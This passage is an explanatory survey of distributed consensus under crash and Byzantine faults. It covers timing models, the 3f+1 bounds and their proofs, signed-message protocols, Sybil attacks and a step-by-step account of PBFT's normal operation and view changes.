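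A temporary attack can keep delaying the system after the network recovers, because the timeouts remain long. Miller and colleagues describe a scenario in which the network splits for 2^D × Δ and recovers just as a crashed replica becomes leader. The replicas then wait another 2^(D+1) × Δ before they start to replace it. With Δ at 100 ms and D at 10, a split of about 102 seconds leads to a further wait of about 205 seconds, even though the network is working again. Shorter timeouts would reduce the wait, but if they are too short, replicas will replace correct leaders before those leaders can finish anything.

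Brief attacks do much less harm. In tests in *Shipwright* (2025), clients got replies after 2 seconds when an attacker blocked one type of message under the first leader, and after 4 or 8 seconds when one or two of the next leaders were also malicious. A faulty leader can also be slow without triggering a timeout. *Cassandra* (2026) reports that when faulty replicas delayed their messages by 50 ms, the latency of HotStuff, another leader-based protocol, rose by nearly 300%, though throughput fell only slightly.

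These attacks work because everyone knows who the next leader will be. *Beyond Leaderless* (Abraham, Alpturer and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who can briefly crash one replica after another. By crashing each new leader, this attacker can stall many protocols forever, even in a synchronous network. The paper proposes a protocol in which several leaders make proposals and the leaders are ranked at random only after the replicas have voted. With two correct leaders and an attacker who can crash one replica at a time, each attempt succeeds with probability at least one half, because the attacker can't predict the ranking.

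### Making random choices

Randomness can also remove the need for a timing assumption. Ben-Or (1983), in *Another Advantage of Free Choice*, gave a protocol that needs no bound on delay and survives crashes as long as a majority of components keep running. Each component starts with a value of 0 or 1 and repeats the following round:

1. Send your value to everyone and wait for n − f values. If more than n/2 of them are the same value v, nominate v to everyone. Otherwise send a blank.
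2. Wait for n − f of these second messages. If more than f of them nominate v, decide v. If at least one nominates v, take v as your value for the next round. If all are blank, choose your next value by flipping a coin.

Two components can't nominate different values in the same round, because each nomination needs votes from more than half of the components. If one component decides v, more than f components must have nominated v. Every other component misses at most f of the second messages, so it receives at least one nomination for v and adopts v. All of them then decide v in the next round.

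If no component decides, there is some chance that all the coins land on the same value and that it matches the value any other components adopted. The attacker may know every component's state and every past coin flip, but it cannot predict the next flip. It therefore cannot plan the endless schedule in the proof by Fischer and colleagues, which depends on knowing how each component will respond to each message. Endless runs still exist, but their total probability is zero.

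The drawback is that reaching agreement can be slow. If ten components flip coins independently, the chance that all ten agree is 1 in 512, and Ben-Or notes that the expected number of rounds may grow exponentially with the number of components. Later protocols use a common coin, a random bit that all components obtain together and nobody can predict. One way to make such a coin is to give each component a share of a secret key, so that the bit appears only when enough components combine their shares.

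HoneyBadgerBFT, the protocol of Miller and colleagues, uses a common coin and has neither a leader nor timeouts. In each round, every replica picks a random batch of waiting transactions, encrypts it and broadcasts it. The replicas then run a separate yes-or-no agreement on whether to include each batch. Once n − f batches have been accepted, they vote no on any they haven't yet voted on. They jointly decrypt the chosen batches only after the choice is final. An attacker who controls delays can influence which batches are included, and could keep out a particular person's payment if it could read the batches before then.

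An attacker who only delays messages can slow HoneyBadgerBFT for as long as the delays last, but the replicas resume as soon as messages arrive, without waiting for long timeouts. In tests by Miller and colleagues, it handled over 20,000 transactions per second on networks of up to about 40 replicas, but only about 1,500 with 104 replicas. They designed it for throughput rather than quick replies. Abraham, Alpturer and colleagues consider another asynchronous protocol, VABA, impractical because it is slow even when nothing goes wrong. HoneyBadgerBFT can still need timing assumptions during setup. Unless the replicas trust someone to hand out the key shares, they have to generate them jointly, and the methods its designers knew of required those assumptions.

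### Which model suits which system

An aircraft bus suits the synchronous model. Its designers control what is connected to it, can give every transmission a fixed slot, and can calculate the longest delay. They also need the model's time bounds, because the flight computers must act on every control cycle and a decision guaranteed only "eventually" may come too late. If a message is late, the designers can count the sender or its link as one of the f faults. They still have to handle messages that are only just late, like those on the TTP/C bus.

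Most data centres should use partial synchrony. The faulty switch at Cloudflare disrupted traffic for six minutes, and nobody would set Δ that high. *Running Distributed Systems like Clockwork* (Newatia, Gifford and colleagues, 2026) argues that a data centre with a single tenant can come close to synchrony if the replicas have their own network, take turns sending and share a clock signal. In a 24-hour test, none of the 6 billion packets sent between two servers was lost or corrupted, but such a short, small test is weak evidence about rare failures. The paper's protocol, which handles only crashes, had about a hundred times the throughput of comparable ones and needed half as many replicas. Abraham, Malkhi and colleagues also recommend their synchronous protocol for services within one data centre. An operator who follows either suggestion should be confident of the bound, because a message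 delayed beyond it could leave replicas with conflicting records, whereas a partially synchronous protocol would only pause.

On the open internet, safety should never depend on a bound on message delay, because attackers can cause delays fairly easily. A partially synchronous protocol is reasonable if users want quick replies and can tolerate occasional stalls. In *BEAT*, Duan, Reiter and Zhang favour asynchronous protocols for high-assurance systems on such networks, because an attacker who controls timing can reduce PBFT's throughput to zero. Their case is strongest for uses such as settling payments between banks, where a sustained attack is plausible and a slower reply does little harm.

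## Counting how many components are needed

The fault model and the timing assumption determine the minimum number of components needed. Under the two-thirds rule for unsigned messages, a system needs at least 3f + 1 components to survive f Byzantine faults. Signatures can lower that number, but only in a synchronous network.

### Why three components cannot survive one traitor

Lamport and colleagues begin with a commander and two lieutenants, and one of the three is a traitor. In the first case, the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack, but Lieutenant 2 tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. IC2 requires Lieutenant 1 to obey a loyal commander, so he must attack.

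Now suppose the commander is the traitor. He orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and Lieutenant 2 truthfully reports his order to Lieutenant 1. Lieutenant 1 has received the same messages as before, so he attacks. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 has to obey an order to retreat, whatever Lieutenant 1 tells him. One loyal lieutenant attacks and the other retreats, which violates IC1. Decentralized Thoughts (2019) summarizes the problem as two parties accusing each other without proof, so that the third cannot decide whom to trust.

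Lamport and colleagues then tell readers to be "very suspicious of such nonrigorous reasoning", because they had seen equally plausible proofs of false results. A sceptic could object that each lieutenant here sends only one report, and that several rounds of questioning might expose the traitor.

Fischer, Lynch and Merritt (1986), in *Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems*, gave a short proof that covers every protocol, however many rounds it takes. Three components, A, B and C, each start with 0 or 1, and if all the correct ones start with the same value, they must decide it. Suppose that some protocol achieves this despite one Byzantine fault. Take two copies of each component's program, start one copy with 0 and the other with 1, and connect all six in a ring:

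A0 – B0 – C0 – A1 – B1 – C1 – back to A0

Each program still has the same kinds of neighbours it would have in a group of three. Every A, for example, is next to a B and a C, so it cannot detect that it is in a ring of six. The ring as a whole does not have to agree on anything, but any two neighbours in it behave exactly as two correct components would in a real group of three whose third member is faulty. The faulty member only has to simulate the other four programs and pass on their messages.

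- B0 and C0 could be the correct components in a group where A is faulty and acts like A0 towards B and like A1 towards C. Both started with 0, so both decide 0.
- A1 and B1 could be the correct components in a group where C is faulty. Both started with 1, so both decide 1.
- C0 and A1 could be the correct components in a group where B is faulty, so they must decide the same value.

But C0 has decided 0 and A1 has decided 1, so no such protocol exists.

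The result also rules out a solution for a commander and two lieutenants, because if one existed, the three components could reach consensus by taking turns as commander. Katz (2021), in *Broadcast and Byzantine Agreement*, notes that the impossibility holds even if nobody can eavesdrop on the messages and the adversary must choose in advance which component to corrupt.

Lamport and colleagues extend the result to larger groups, whose members they call Albanian generals. If six Albanian generals had a protocol that survived two traitors, three Byzantine generals could use it by each playing two Albanians. A single traitor among the three would control only two Albanians, so the protocol would still work. This contradicts the result that three generals cannot survive one traitor. The same argument rules out a protocol for 3f or fewer generals with f traitors, because each of the three Byzantine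 generals plays at most f Albanians.

Settling for approximate agreement doesn't help either. Suppose the lieutenants only had to attack within 10 minutes of one another, and within 10 minutes of the time a loyal commander named. Three generals who could do this could also agree exactly on whether to attack. The commander would send 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat". A lieutenant whose time was 1:10 or earlier would attack, and one whose time was 1:50 or later would retreat. A lieutenant with a time in between would copy the other's decision, or retreat if the other had not decided either. Two loyal lieutenants' times would be too close for one to attack and the other to retreat, so the generals would reach exact agreement, which is impossible when one of the three may be a traitor.

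### How four generals manage it

With a fourth general, the lieutenants can outvote a single liar. Lamport and colleagues call their algorithm for unsigned messages OM(f), for "oral messages". It assumes that messages arrive intact, that the receiver knows who sent each one, and that the receiver can detect when one is missing, which requires a synchronous network. OM(1) has three steps:

1. The commander sends an order to each lieutenant.
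2. Each lieutenant tells the others which order he received. If he received none, he reports "retreat".
3. Each lieutenant takes the majority of the orders he now holds, including his own, or retreats if there is no majority.

Suppose the commander is loyal and orders an attack, but Lieutenant 3 tells the other two that he received "retreat". Lieutenants 1 and 2 each have two reports of "attack" and one of "retreat", so both attack.

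Now suppose the lieutenants are all loyal but the commander sends "attack" to Lieutenant 1, "retreat" to Lieutenant 2 and nothing to Lieutenant 3. After the exchange, all three hold the same list (attack, retreat, retreat), so they all retreat. When the commander sends every order, the algorithm takes 9 messages, 3 from him and 6 from the lieutenants.

One exchange is not enough when two of the seven generals are traitors. Suppose the commander and Lieutenant 6 are the traitors. The commander sends "attack" to Lieutenants 1, 2 and 3 and "retreat" to Lieutenants 4 and 5. Lieutenant 6 then tells the first three that he received "attack" and the other two that he received "retreat". Lieutenant 1 counts four votes to two for attacking. Lieutenant 4 counts three votes each way, finds no majority and retreats.

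The trick worked because Lieutenant 6 gave different reports to different colleagues. OM(2) stops this from working by checking each report as if it were an order. Each lieutenant passes on what he received by acting as commander in a separate run of OM(1). In the stage-by-stage count from Imperial College London lecture slides, the commander sends 6 messages, each of the 6 lieutenants sends 5, and each of those 30 leads to 4 more, for a total of 6 + 30 + 120 = 156.

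The proof that OM(f) works for more than 3f generals has two cases:

- If the commander is loyal, the loyal lieutenants all receive the true order. Each level of relaying leaves out one general, but even at the last level more than 2f generals remain. Loyal lieutenants are therefore always a majority of those voting, and the true order wins.
- If the commander is a traitor, at most f − 1 lieutenants are. More than 3(f − 1) generals take part in each relay, which is enough for OM(f − 1) to work. All loyal lieutenants therefore end up with the same list and take the same majority.

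The number of messages grows so fast that sending one order among 31 generals, ten of them traitors, takes more than two quadrillion. Katz describes a protocol called phase king that needs far fewer messages to agree on a single bit. In each phase, the components exchange their values, then tell one another whether at least n − f components sent them the same value. One component, the king, then sends out its own value. A component keeps its value if at least n − f components reported such support for it, and otherwise adopts the king's value.

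The phase king algorithm runs f + 1 phases with a different king in each, so at least one king is correct. After a correct king's phase, all correct components hold the same value, and later kings cannot change it. The algorithm also needs more than 3f components, but 31 components can use it to agree on a commander's order with about 21,000 messages.

### The same bound from quorums

A practical protocol usually acts once a quorum has voted for the same proposal, rather than relaying everyone's reports. Two requirements determine how large a quorum can be and how many components the system needs.

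First, a quorum can have at most n − f members. The f faulty components may never vote, and a protocol that needed their votes could wait forever.

Second, any two quorums must have more than f members in common. At least one of those members is then correct, and a correct component never votes for two conflicting proposals. Two quorums of n − f members cast 2(n − f) votes in total. Only n components exist, so at least 2(n − f) − n = n − 2f of them belong to both quorums. This overlap must exceed f, so n must exceed 3f.

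| Components (n) | Faults (f) | Quorum (n − f) | Smallest overlap (n − 2f) | Correct members guaranteed in the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

This is why the partially synchronous protocol in the previous section had four replicas and required three matching votes. Crash faults need fewer components because a crashed component never votes for two conflicting proposals. An overlap of one member is enough, so n − 2f must be at least 1, which means n must be at least 2f + 1.

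Castro and Liskov get the same number from the replies to a single request. A replica can wait for only n − f replies, because f components may be faulty and silent. But the silent ones may be correct and just slow, in which case f of the replies received could be false. The n − 2f correct replies have to outnumber the false ones, so again n must be larger than 3f. They add that replicas beyond 3f + 1 only slow the system down unless there are enough of them to survive another fault; five or six replicas, for example, survive one Byzantine fault, just as four do.

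### What signatures change in a synchronous network

The ring argument fails when messages must be signed. To imitate the rest of the ring, the faulty component has to fabricate messages from other components. As Roughgarden points out in his lecture notes, it can't do that if the messages need signatures it can't forge.

With signed orders, three generals can survive one traitor among them. The two lieutenants show each other the orders they received. If the commander ordered one to attack and the other to retreat, each lieutenant sees two conflicting orders with the commander's signature, so both know that he is a traitor and can follow a fixed rule such as "retreat". If the commander is loyal, a lying lieutenant has no signed order to support his lie.

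The lieutenants also need a rule for when an order is too late to accept. Decentralized Thoughts (2019) shows what happens without one. In round 1 the commander sends a signed order, and in round 2 everyone forwards it. A treacherous commander can send nothing in round 1, then send "attack" to Lieutenant 1 alone in round 2. Lieutenant 1 accepts the order but has no time to forward it, so he attacks while Lieutenant 2, who has received nothing, retreats.

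*Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement* (Dolev and Strong, 1982) solves this by requiring more signatures in later rounds. Each component that forwards an order adds its signature. An order that arrives in round k counts only if k different components have signed it, starting with the commander. In the example, Lieutenant 1 rejects the late order because it has only one signature.

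The protocol runs for f + 1 rounds. A correct component that accepts an order before the last round has time to sign it and send it to everyone else. An order that arrives in the last round has f + 1 signatures, so at least one comes from a correct component, which has already sent the order to everyone. In both cases, all correct components receive the order. Each one needs to forward at most two different orders, because two are enough to show that the commander is faulty, and this keeps the number of messages roughly proportional to n². Lamport and colleagues had published a similar algorithm, but they do not seem to have stated the rule about late orders.

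The method works for any number of traitors, but every component must start with the same list of public keys, which Katz stresses is crucial. If components held different keys for the commander, they could disagree about which orders he had signed.

Signatures help less when the components have to agree on their own inputs. Suppose four components follow the protocol, two as if they had started with 0 and two as if they had started with 1. If the second pair are faulty and lying about their inputs, the correct components both started with 0 and must decide 0. If the first pair are lying instead, the correct components must decide 1. The messages and signatures are identical in both cases, so no protocol can decide correctly in both. Correct components must therefore be a majority, so n must be at least 2f + 1.

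Outside clients create the same requirement. A component that took part in the signed protocol observed when each order arrived, but it can't prove this later to a client that was offline. The client has to rely on the components' answers, and if half or more of the components are faulty, it can't determine which answer is true. A replicated service therefore needs at least 2f + 1 replicas, even with signatures and a synchronous network.

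### Why signatures do not help under partial synchrony

If messages can be arbitrarily late, signatures do not reduce the number of components at all. Dwork and colleagues prove this by dividing the components into three groups, P, Q and R, with at most f members each. Consider three situations:

- **R has crashed.** Everyone in P and Q starts with 0. They can't wait for R forever, so they eventually decide 0.
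- **P has crashed.** Everyone in Q and R starts with 1. They eventually decide 1.
- **Q is faulty.** P starts with 0 and R with 1, and the network delays all messages between them until both have decided. Q treats P as it did in the first situation and R as it did in the second.

In the third situation, P decides 0 because it cannot tell that R is still running, and R decides 1 because it cannot tell that P is. Two groups of correct components have made different decisions, and Q only had to sign conflicting messages in its own name, without forging any. Some designs use trusted hardware to prevent this kind of equivocation, so they can work with only 2f + 1 replicas.

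For crash faults, two groups are enough to prove the bound. If each group has at most f members and the network separates them, each must eventually assume the other has crashed and decide alone. They may then decide differently, so n must be at least 2f + 1. Dwork and colleagues show that this number is also enough for omission faults, which is why Raft clusters can tolerate lost messages without adding replicas.

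This table gives the smallest number of components that can reach consensus on their own inputs, based on the results of Dwork and colleagues, Katz and Decentralized Thoughts (2021):

| Fault | Synchronous | Partially synchronous | Asynchronous, with random choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | f + 1 | 2f + 1 | 2f + 1 |
| Byzantine, with signatures | 2f + 1 | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 |
| Byzantine, without signatures | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 |

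The last column assumes random choices because Fischer and colleagues proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision, however many components there are.

Sources disagree about the synchronous entry for signatures. Dwork and colleagues list no upper limit on the number of faults in that case. They assume that a designated sender has signed every starting value, so a faulty component cannot pretend to have started with a different one. Without that assumption, at least 2f + 1 components are needed.

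### Rounds, links and messages

Having enough components doesn't make agreement fast. Dolev and Strong prove that a deterministic protocol needs at least f + 1 rounds in the worst case, even with signatures, and even if the faulty components do nothing worse than fail to pass on messages. (The proof assumes that at least two components are correct.)

The case of one fault and one round shows why. The commander sends signed orders, and the lieutenants have to decide without consulting one another. In the first run, he orders everyone to retreat, and they do. In each later run, he changes the order to "attack" for one more lieutenant. The others receive the same orders as in the previous run, so they make the same decision, and the one whose order changed has to agree with them. The lieutenants therefore still retreat when the commander has ordered all of them to attack. This violates IC2,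 because a loyal commander could have sent those orders. A second round would let the lieutenants compare orders, but a second traitor could interfere with the comparison, and so on.

With ten faults and rounds of 100 ms, the worst case takes at least 1.1 seconds. Random choices can reduce the average time. The protocol in *Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds* takes 10 rounds on average against an adversary that chooses in advance which components to corrupt, and 16 against a strong adaptive adversary. Neither average depends on the number of components.

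The bounds so far also assume that every component can send messages directly to every other. In a sparser network, some messages have to pass through intermediaries, which may be faulty. Without signatures, there must be at least 2f + 1 separate routes between any two components that have no direct link. With only 2f routes, the faulty components could change every message on half of them, and the receiver could not tell which of the two values was true. With 2f + 1, most routes deliver the true value. The extended version of OM by Lamport and colleagues needs more links than this, but Danny Dolev soon found an algorithm that needs only 2f + 1 routes.

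With signatures, one route of correct components is enough, because a faulty intermediary can block a signed message but not alter it. Lamport and colleagues show that their signed algorithm works whenever the correct components can all reach one another without going through a faulty one. *Byzantine Consensus in Directed Graphs with Message Authentication* (Vaidya and Tseng, 2026) gives the exact conditions for consensus in networks where some links carry messages only one way.

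The number of messages has a lower limit too. *Bounds on Information Exchange for Byzantine Agreement* (Dolev and Reischuk, 1982) proves that to tolerate f faults, correct components must send at least (1 + f/2)² messages in the worst case, even with signatures. That is 2,601 messages for 100 faults and 251,001 for 1,000.

The proof concerns components that receive no messages. Each must choose a default, and at least half of the lieutenants must have the same one. In the proof, this default is "retreat", a loyal commander orders an attack, and 1 + f/2 of the lieutenants with that default are faulty. These faulty lieutenants send nothing to one another and ignore the first f/2 messages they each receive from anyone else, but otherwise follow the protocol.

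If one of them, p, receives at most f/2 messages from outside the group, there is a second scenario in which p is correct and the components that sent those messages are faulty and withhold them. There are still at most f faults, with f/2 in the group and up to f/2 outside it. The other correct components can't distinguish the two scenarios, because p was already behaving as if it had received no messages, so they attack. But p has now received no messages, so it retreats. To prevent this, each of the 1 + f/2 lieutenants has to receive at least 1 + f/2 messages, which gives the total.

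Without signatures, the minimum is n(f + 1)/4 messages, or about 7,600 for 301 components and 100 faults. The quadratic limit applies only when many components are actually faulty. Spiegelman (2020) shows that the minimum for deterministic protocols grows with the number of actual faults multiplied by the number the protocol is designed to survive. A protocol can therefore need much less communication when no components are faulty.

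### When one attacker can pose as many

All these counts assume that each component has only one identity. Suppose three correct components run a protocol that anyone may join. If an attacker joins once, there are four components and the system can survive. If the attacker joins twice under different names, there are five components, two of them faulty, and five can survive only one Byzantine fault. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) gave this kind of attack its name.

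Whoever installs the machines in an aircraft or a data centre can list them, but on an open network somebody has to vouch that each identity belongs to a different participant. Douceur argues that without a central authority to do this, Sybil attacks are always possible in practice.

One alternative is to make each identity prove that it has its own resources. For example, a component could send every applicant a random number y and ask for values x and z such that a hash of x, y and z together ends in a certain number of zeros. The applicant can find them only by trying many values, but checking an answer takes a single calculation. An attacker with one computer would struggle to solve puzzles for a thousand identities at once.

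Douceur identifies several weaknesses in this approach:

- An attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest legitimate participant can support ten identities.
- Everyone has to take the test at the same time. Otherwise, an attacker can solve the puzzle for one identity and then reuse the same computer for the next.
- Letting accepted identities vouch for new ones makes things worse. If q existing members can admit a newcomer, an attacker who controls q members can admit as many false identities as it likes.

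These advantages reduce the number of attackers a system can survive. If a system tolerates faults in a third of its identities and each attacker can create ten, it survives only if fewer than about one participant in thirty is an attacker.

Proof of work, which Bitcoin uses, counts computing power instead of identities. Participants compete to solve hash puzzles, and the winner adds the next block of transactions to a shared record. Dividing a computer's power among a thousand identities doesn't improve its chances. The puzzles never stop, so nobody can solve one puzzle to qualify and then reuse the same machine to support another identity. An attacker with ten times the computing power still has ten times the influence, but the system accounts for this by assuming a limit on the attacker's share of all computing power. According to Decentralized Thoughts, proof of work can also replace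 the shared list of public keys in a synchronous network, allowing the system to survive as long as the attacker controls less than half of the total computing power.

Proof of stake weights each participant's vote by how much of the system's currency they have deposited, so a thousand accounts with one coin each have the same weight as one account with a thousand coins. The quorum calculation is the same as before, but with coins in place of components. Any two quorums that each hold more than two-thirds of the stake must share more than a third of it. If faulty participants hold less than a third, some of the shared stake belongs to a correct participant, who will not vote for two conflicting proposals. An attacker who acquires a third or more of the stake can break this guarantee, however many other people take part.

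## Running a replicated service with Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance

Castro and Liskov's protocol, PBFT, runs a service on n = 3f + 1 replicas in a partially synchronous network, and many later protocols borrow from it. It grew out of Viewstamped Replication, a protocol for crash faults that Barbara Liskov's group at MIT developed in the 1980s. In both protocols, one replica, the primary, orders the clients' requests by numbering them. The other replicas, called backups, replace the primary if it seems to have failed. Each primary serves for a numbered period called a view. In PBFT, the primary of view v is replica v mod n, so an attacker cannot influence which replica becomes primary next.

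In Viewstamped Replication, the backups accept the numbers that the primary assigns to requests. This is unsafe if the primary may be Byzantine, because it could give two requests the same number. Liskov (2010), in *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, states the principle behind PBFT's solution as "we can trust the group but not the individuals". In PBFT, a replica takes each step only when enough others have sent it matching messages.

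### One request, step by step

Suppose there are four replicas, numbered 0 to 3, so f = 1 and a quorum has three members. Replica 0 is the primary of view 0, and replica 3 is faulty and silent. A client wants to pay Alice, and the replicas have already executed requests 1 to 6.

1. **Request.** The client signs its request, X, with a timestamp and sends it to replica 0. Each replica remembers the timestamp of the last request it executed for each client and ignores older ones, so nobody can replay X later to pay Alice twice.

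2. **Pre-prepare.** Replica 0 gives X the number 7. It sends the backups X and a signed message containing the view number, the sequence number and a digest of X, which is a short hash that identifies the request. Each backup checks the signatures and the digest, and checks that it is in view 0 and that 7 is in the range of numbers currently in use. It also checks that it has not accepted a different request as number 7 in this view. At this point it knows only what the primary told it.

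3. **Prepare.** Each backup that accepts the assignment sends a signed prepare message, with the same view, number and digest, to all the other replicas. A replica has prepared X when it holds the pre-prepare and 2f matching prepares from different backups, counting its own. Here it needs two, from replicas 1 and 2. The pre-prepare serves as the primary's vote, so the replica now knows that a quorum of three has assigned number 7 to X. Because any two quorums share a correct replica, no other request can gather a quorum for number 7 in view 0.

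4. **Commit.** Each replica that has prepared X sends a commit message to all the others and waits for 2f + 1 matching commits, including its own. Replicas 0, 1 and 2 supply the three needed. Each then knows that at least f + 1 correct replicas have prepared X. It executes X as soon as it has executed every request with a lower number.

5. **Reply.** Each replica sends its result directly to the client, which accepts a result once f + 1 replicas have returned it. Two matching replies are enough here because at least one comes from a correct replica.

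If the client doesn't get enough replies in time, it sends request X to every replica. Replicas that have already executed X resend their replies. The others forward X to the primary and start a timer.

### Why one round of voting is not enough

Replicas cannot safely execute X as soon as they have prepared it. No other request can then become number 7 in that view, but one could after a view change.

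Suppose all four replicas are correct but the network is slow. The pre-prepare reaches replicas 1 and 2, and replica 1's prepare reaches replica 2. Replica 2 now has the pre-prepare and two prepares, so it executes X and pays Alice. The network delays replica 2's own messages, so no other replica can prepare X. The others eventually give up on the primary and move to view 1, where replica 1 is the primary.

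Replica 1 must determine what happened in view 0, but it can count on only three reports, including its own, because the fourth replica may be faulty. It receives the other two from replicas 0 and 3. None of these three replicas has prepared X, so replica 1 assigns number 7 to a different request, Y, which pays Bob. All three then pay Bob, but replica 2 has already paid Alice.

The commit phase prevents this. Replica 2 has only its own commit, so it doesn't execute X. If it had three commits, at least two correct replicas would have prepared X, and any three reports would include at least one from those two.

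Replica 1 had voted for X itself, so one might suggest that a new primary should simply keep any request that has received a vote. That fails when a faulty primary has collected votes for two requests. Harvard's *PBFT*, a set of course notes, shows why with seven servers, two of which may be faulty, so that a quorum is five. Server 1 is a faulty leader. It proposes red to servers 2 and 3 and blue to servers 4 and 5. These four exchange votes and find that they are evenly split. They have heard nothing from servers 6 and 7, and there are two possible reasons why server 6 is silent:

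- Server 6 has crashed. Servers 2 to 5 and server 7 must decide without it, and they may choose blue.
- Server 6 is correct, but the network is losing everything it sends. Server 7 is faulty, and both it and server 1 have sent server 6 votes for red. With its own vote and those of servers 2 and 3, server 6 has five votes for red.

Servers 2 to 5 cannot tell which of these is true. If five votes were enough to decide, server 6 could decide red while the others decided blue. With a second exchange, server 6 must wait until it learns that four other servers have also collected five votes for red.

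### A primary that gives one number to two requests

Now suppose replica 0 is faulty and the three backups are correct. An account holds enough money for either X or Y but not both. Replica 0 assigns number 7 to X in its messages to replicas 1 and 2, but to Y in its message to replica 3.

Replicas 1 and 2 exchange prepares for X, so both prepare it. Replica 3 has only its own prepare for Y and needs one from another backup. Replicas 1 and 2 won't send one, because they have already accepted X as number 7. A prepare from replica 0 wouldn't count, because it is the primary and its pre-prepare already serves as its vote. No correct replica can prepare Y, so the attempt to get both payments executed has already failed.

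Replicas 1 and 2 now hold two commits for X and need a third, which leaves replica 0 with a choice:

- If it sends them a commit, both execute X, and the client receives two matching replies. Replica 3 is stuck at number 7, but it hasn't executed anything wrong. Replica 0 cannot use it to give another client an old balance, because an ordinary request to read the balance would be number 8 or later, and replica 3 cannot execute that before number 7.
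- If it sends no commit, no replica executes either payment. The backups time out and replace the primary.

Replica 0 could instead send a different request to each backup. Each backup would then have only one prepare, so no request would be prepared and the backups would again replace the primary. MIT's *6.5840 2024 Lecture 22* (2024) works through the cases according to how many correct replicas collect enough matching prepares. In each case, either all replicas that execute a request execute the same one, or the service stalls until a new primary takes over.

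Liskov points out that if the primary signs conflicting pre-prepares, a replica that obtains both can use them as proof to force a view change without waiting for a timeout.

### Replacing the primary

A backup starts a timer when it receives a request that it has not yet executed. If the timer runs out, the backup stops taking part in the current view and sends every replica a signed view-change message. This message contains:

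- the number of its last stable checkpoint, which is a saved state that a quorum has confirmed, with the 2f + 1 signed messages that confirm it
- a certificate for every request it has prepared since then, made up of the pre-prepare and the 2f matching prepares.

The primary of the next view waits until it has 2f + 1 view-change messages, including its own. It starts from the latest checkpoint in those messages and goes through the later sequence numbers in order, up to the highest that any certificate covers. If it finds a certificate for a number, it must propose the certified request again with the same number. If it finds none, it fills the gap with a null request, which goes through the protocol but does nothing when executed. A null request can't replace a committed request, because at least one of the 2f + 1 messages would contain a certificate for the committed one.

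The certificates matter because a majority of the reports can be wrong. Suppose the faulty primary sends its commit only to replica 2. Replica 2 then has three commits and pays Alice, but the network delays all of replica 2's subsequent messages. Replicas 1 and 3 time out, and replica 1 becomes the primary of view 1. Replicas 0 and 3 both report to it that number 7 was Y. Replica 3 is correctly reporting what it was told. Of the three, only replica 1 reports X, so a majority vote would overturn a payment that replica 2 has already made. Liskov notes that, in general, up to 2f of the 2f + 1 reports can be for the wrong request.

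Replica 1 has a certificate for X, made up of replica 0's signed pre-prepare and the prepares from replicas 1 and 2. Nobody can produce a certificate for Y, because only one backup signed a prepare for it. Replica 1 therefore has to propose X as number 7 again.

Two different requests can have valid certificates for the same sequence number if the certificates come from different views. The new primary then uses the one from the later view. Suppose replica 2 prepared X as number 7 in view 0, and the replicas then prepared Y as number 7 in view 1. If X had committed, the primary of view 1 would have had to propose it again, and no correct backup would have voted for Y. The certificate for Y therefore shows that X did not commit in view 0. Y may have committed in view 1, so the new primary chooses Y.

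A faulty new primary cannot leave out a committed request without the backups noticing. It lists the requests to carry over in a new-view message, which must include the 2f + 1 signed view-change messages it used. The primary can choose which view-change messages to include, but any 2f + 1 of them contain a correct replica's certificate for every committed request that the checkpoint doesn't already cover. The backups repeat the primary's calculation and reject the new-view message if their results differ. If the results match, the replicas run the prepare and commit phases again for each listed request, but no replica executes a request it has already executed.

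Castro and Liskov add rules about timing, so that correct replicas spend long enough in the same view to get something done:

- A replica that has asked for a new view waits for 2f + 1 view-change messages before it starts timing the new primary. If that view fails too, it doubles the timeout.
- A replica that receives requests for a later view from f + 1 others joins them, even if its own timer has not run out. At least one of those requests came from a correct replica.
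- The f faulty replicas can't remove a working primary by themselves, and the fixed rotation means that at most f primaries in a row can be faulty.

View changes can be fast. In *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (2002), Castro and Liskov measured an average view-change time of 0.6 ms on an idle system with four replicas and 7 ms when half of the client's operations were writes. One view change took 607 ms because a replica was out of date and had to fetch a checkpoint. They triggered the view changes deliberately, so the times don't include the wait before the backups decide that a primary has failed.

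Decentralized Thoughts (2025) presents a variant in which the leader changes after every block of requests. Every view begins with reports from the replicas, so the variant needs no separate procedure for replacing a failed leader. It is easier to prove correct, but its steps follow a fixed timetable based on the maximum message delay Δ, whereas replicas in the original protocol can act as soon as messages arrive.

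### Checkpoints and water marks

A replica must keep its messages about a request after executing the request, because it may need the certificate in a later view change. It can't keep them all forever, so PBFT replicas take periodic checkpoints. In the configuration that Castro and Liskov tested, each replica computes a digest of the service's entire state after every 128 requests and sends it to the others. When a replica has 2f + 1 matching digests for the same sequence number, the checkpoint is stable, and the replica discards all messages up to that number.

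The last stable checkpoint also sets the range of sequence numbers that a replica will accept. The low water mark is that checkpoint's sequence number, and the high water mark is a fixed distance above it, such as 256. With that distance, a replica whose last stable checkpoint is at 128 accepts numbers from 129 to 384. Without the high water mark, a faulty primary could use up the sequence numbers by choosing a very large one.

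Checkpoints also let a replica that has fallen behind, such as replica 3 in the example, catch up without the messages it missed. It first obtains the digest of a checkpoint from f + 1 replicas, at least one of which must be correct. It can then fetch the data from any replica and check it against the digest. In the 2002 version, the digests form a tree, from one for the whole state down to one for each 4 KB page, so the replica downloads only the pages that differ. In tests, it fetched about 5 MB per second. If clients change the data faster than that, the replica may never catch up.

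### Replacing signatures with shared keys

The protocol described so far signs every message, which was slow on the computers of the 1990s. Castro and Liskov cite a 200 MHz processor that took 43 milliseconds to produce one signature. The same processor needed about 10 microseconds to compute a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that depends on the message and on a secret key shared by the sender and receiver. A replica that sends the same message to several others attaches a separate MAC for each.

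A message authentication code (MAC) lets the receiver verify who sent a message but not prove it to anyone else, because both parties hold the key and either could have produced the tag. This is a problem for certificates, which replicas must be able to pass on to other replicas. The 1999 version of PBFT therefore kept signatures for view-change and new-view messages, which replicas rarely send.

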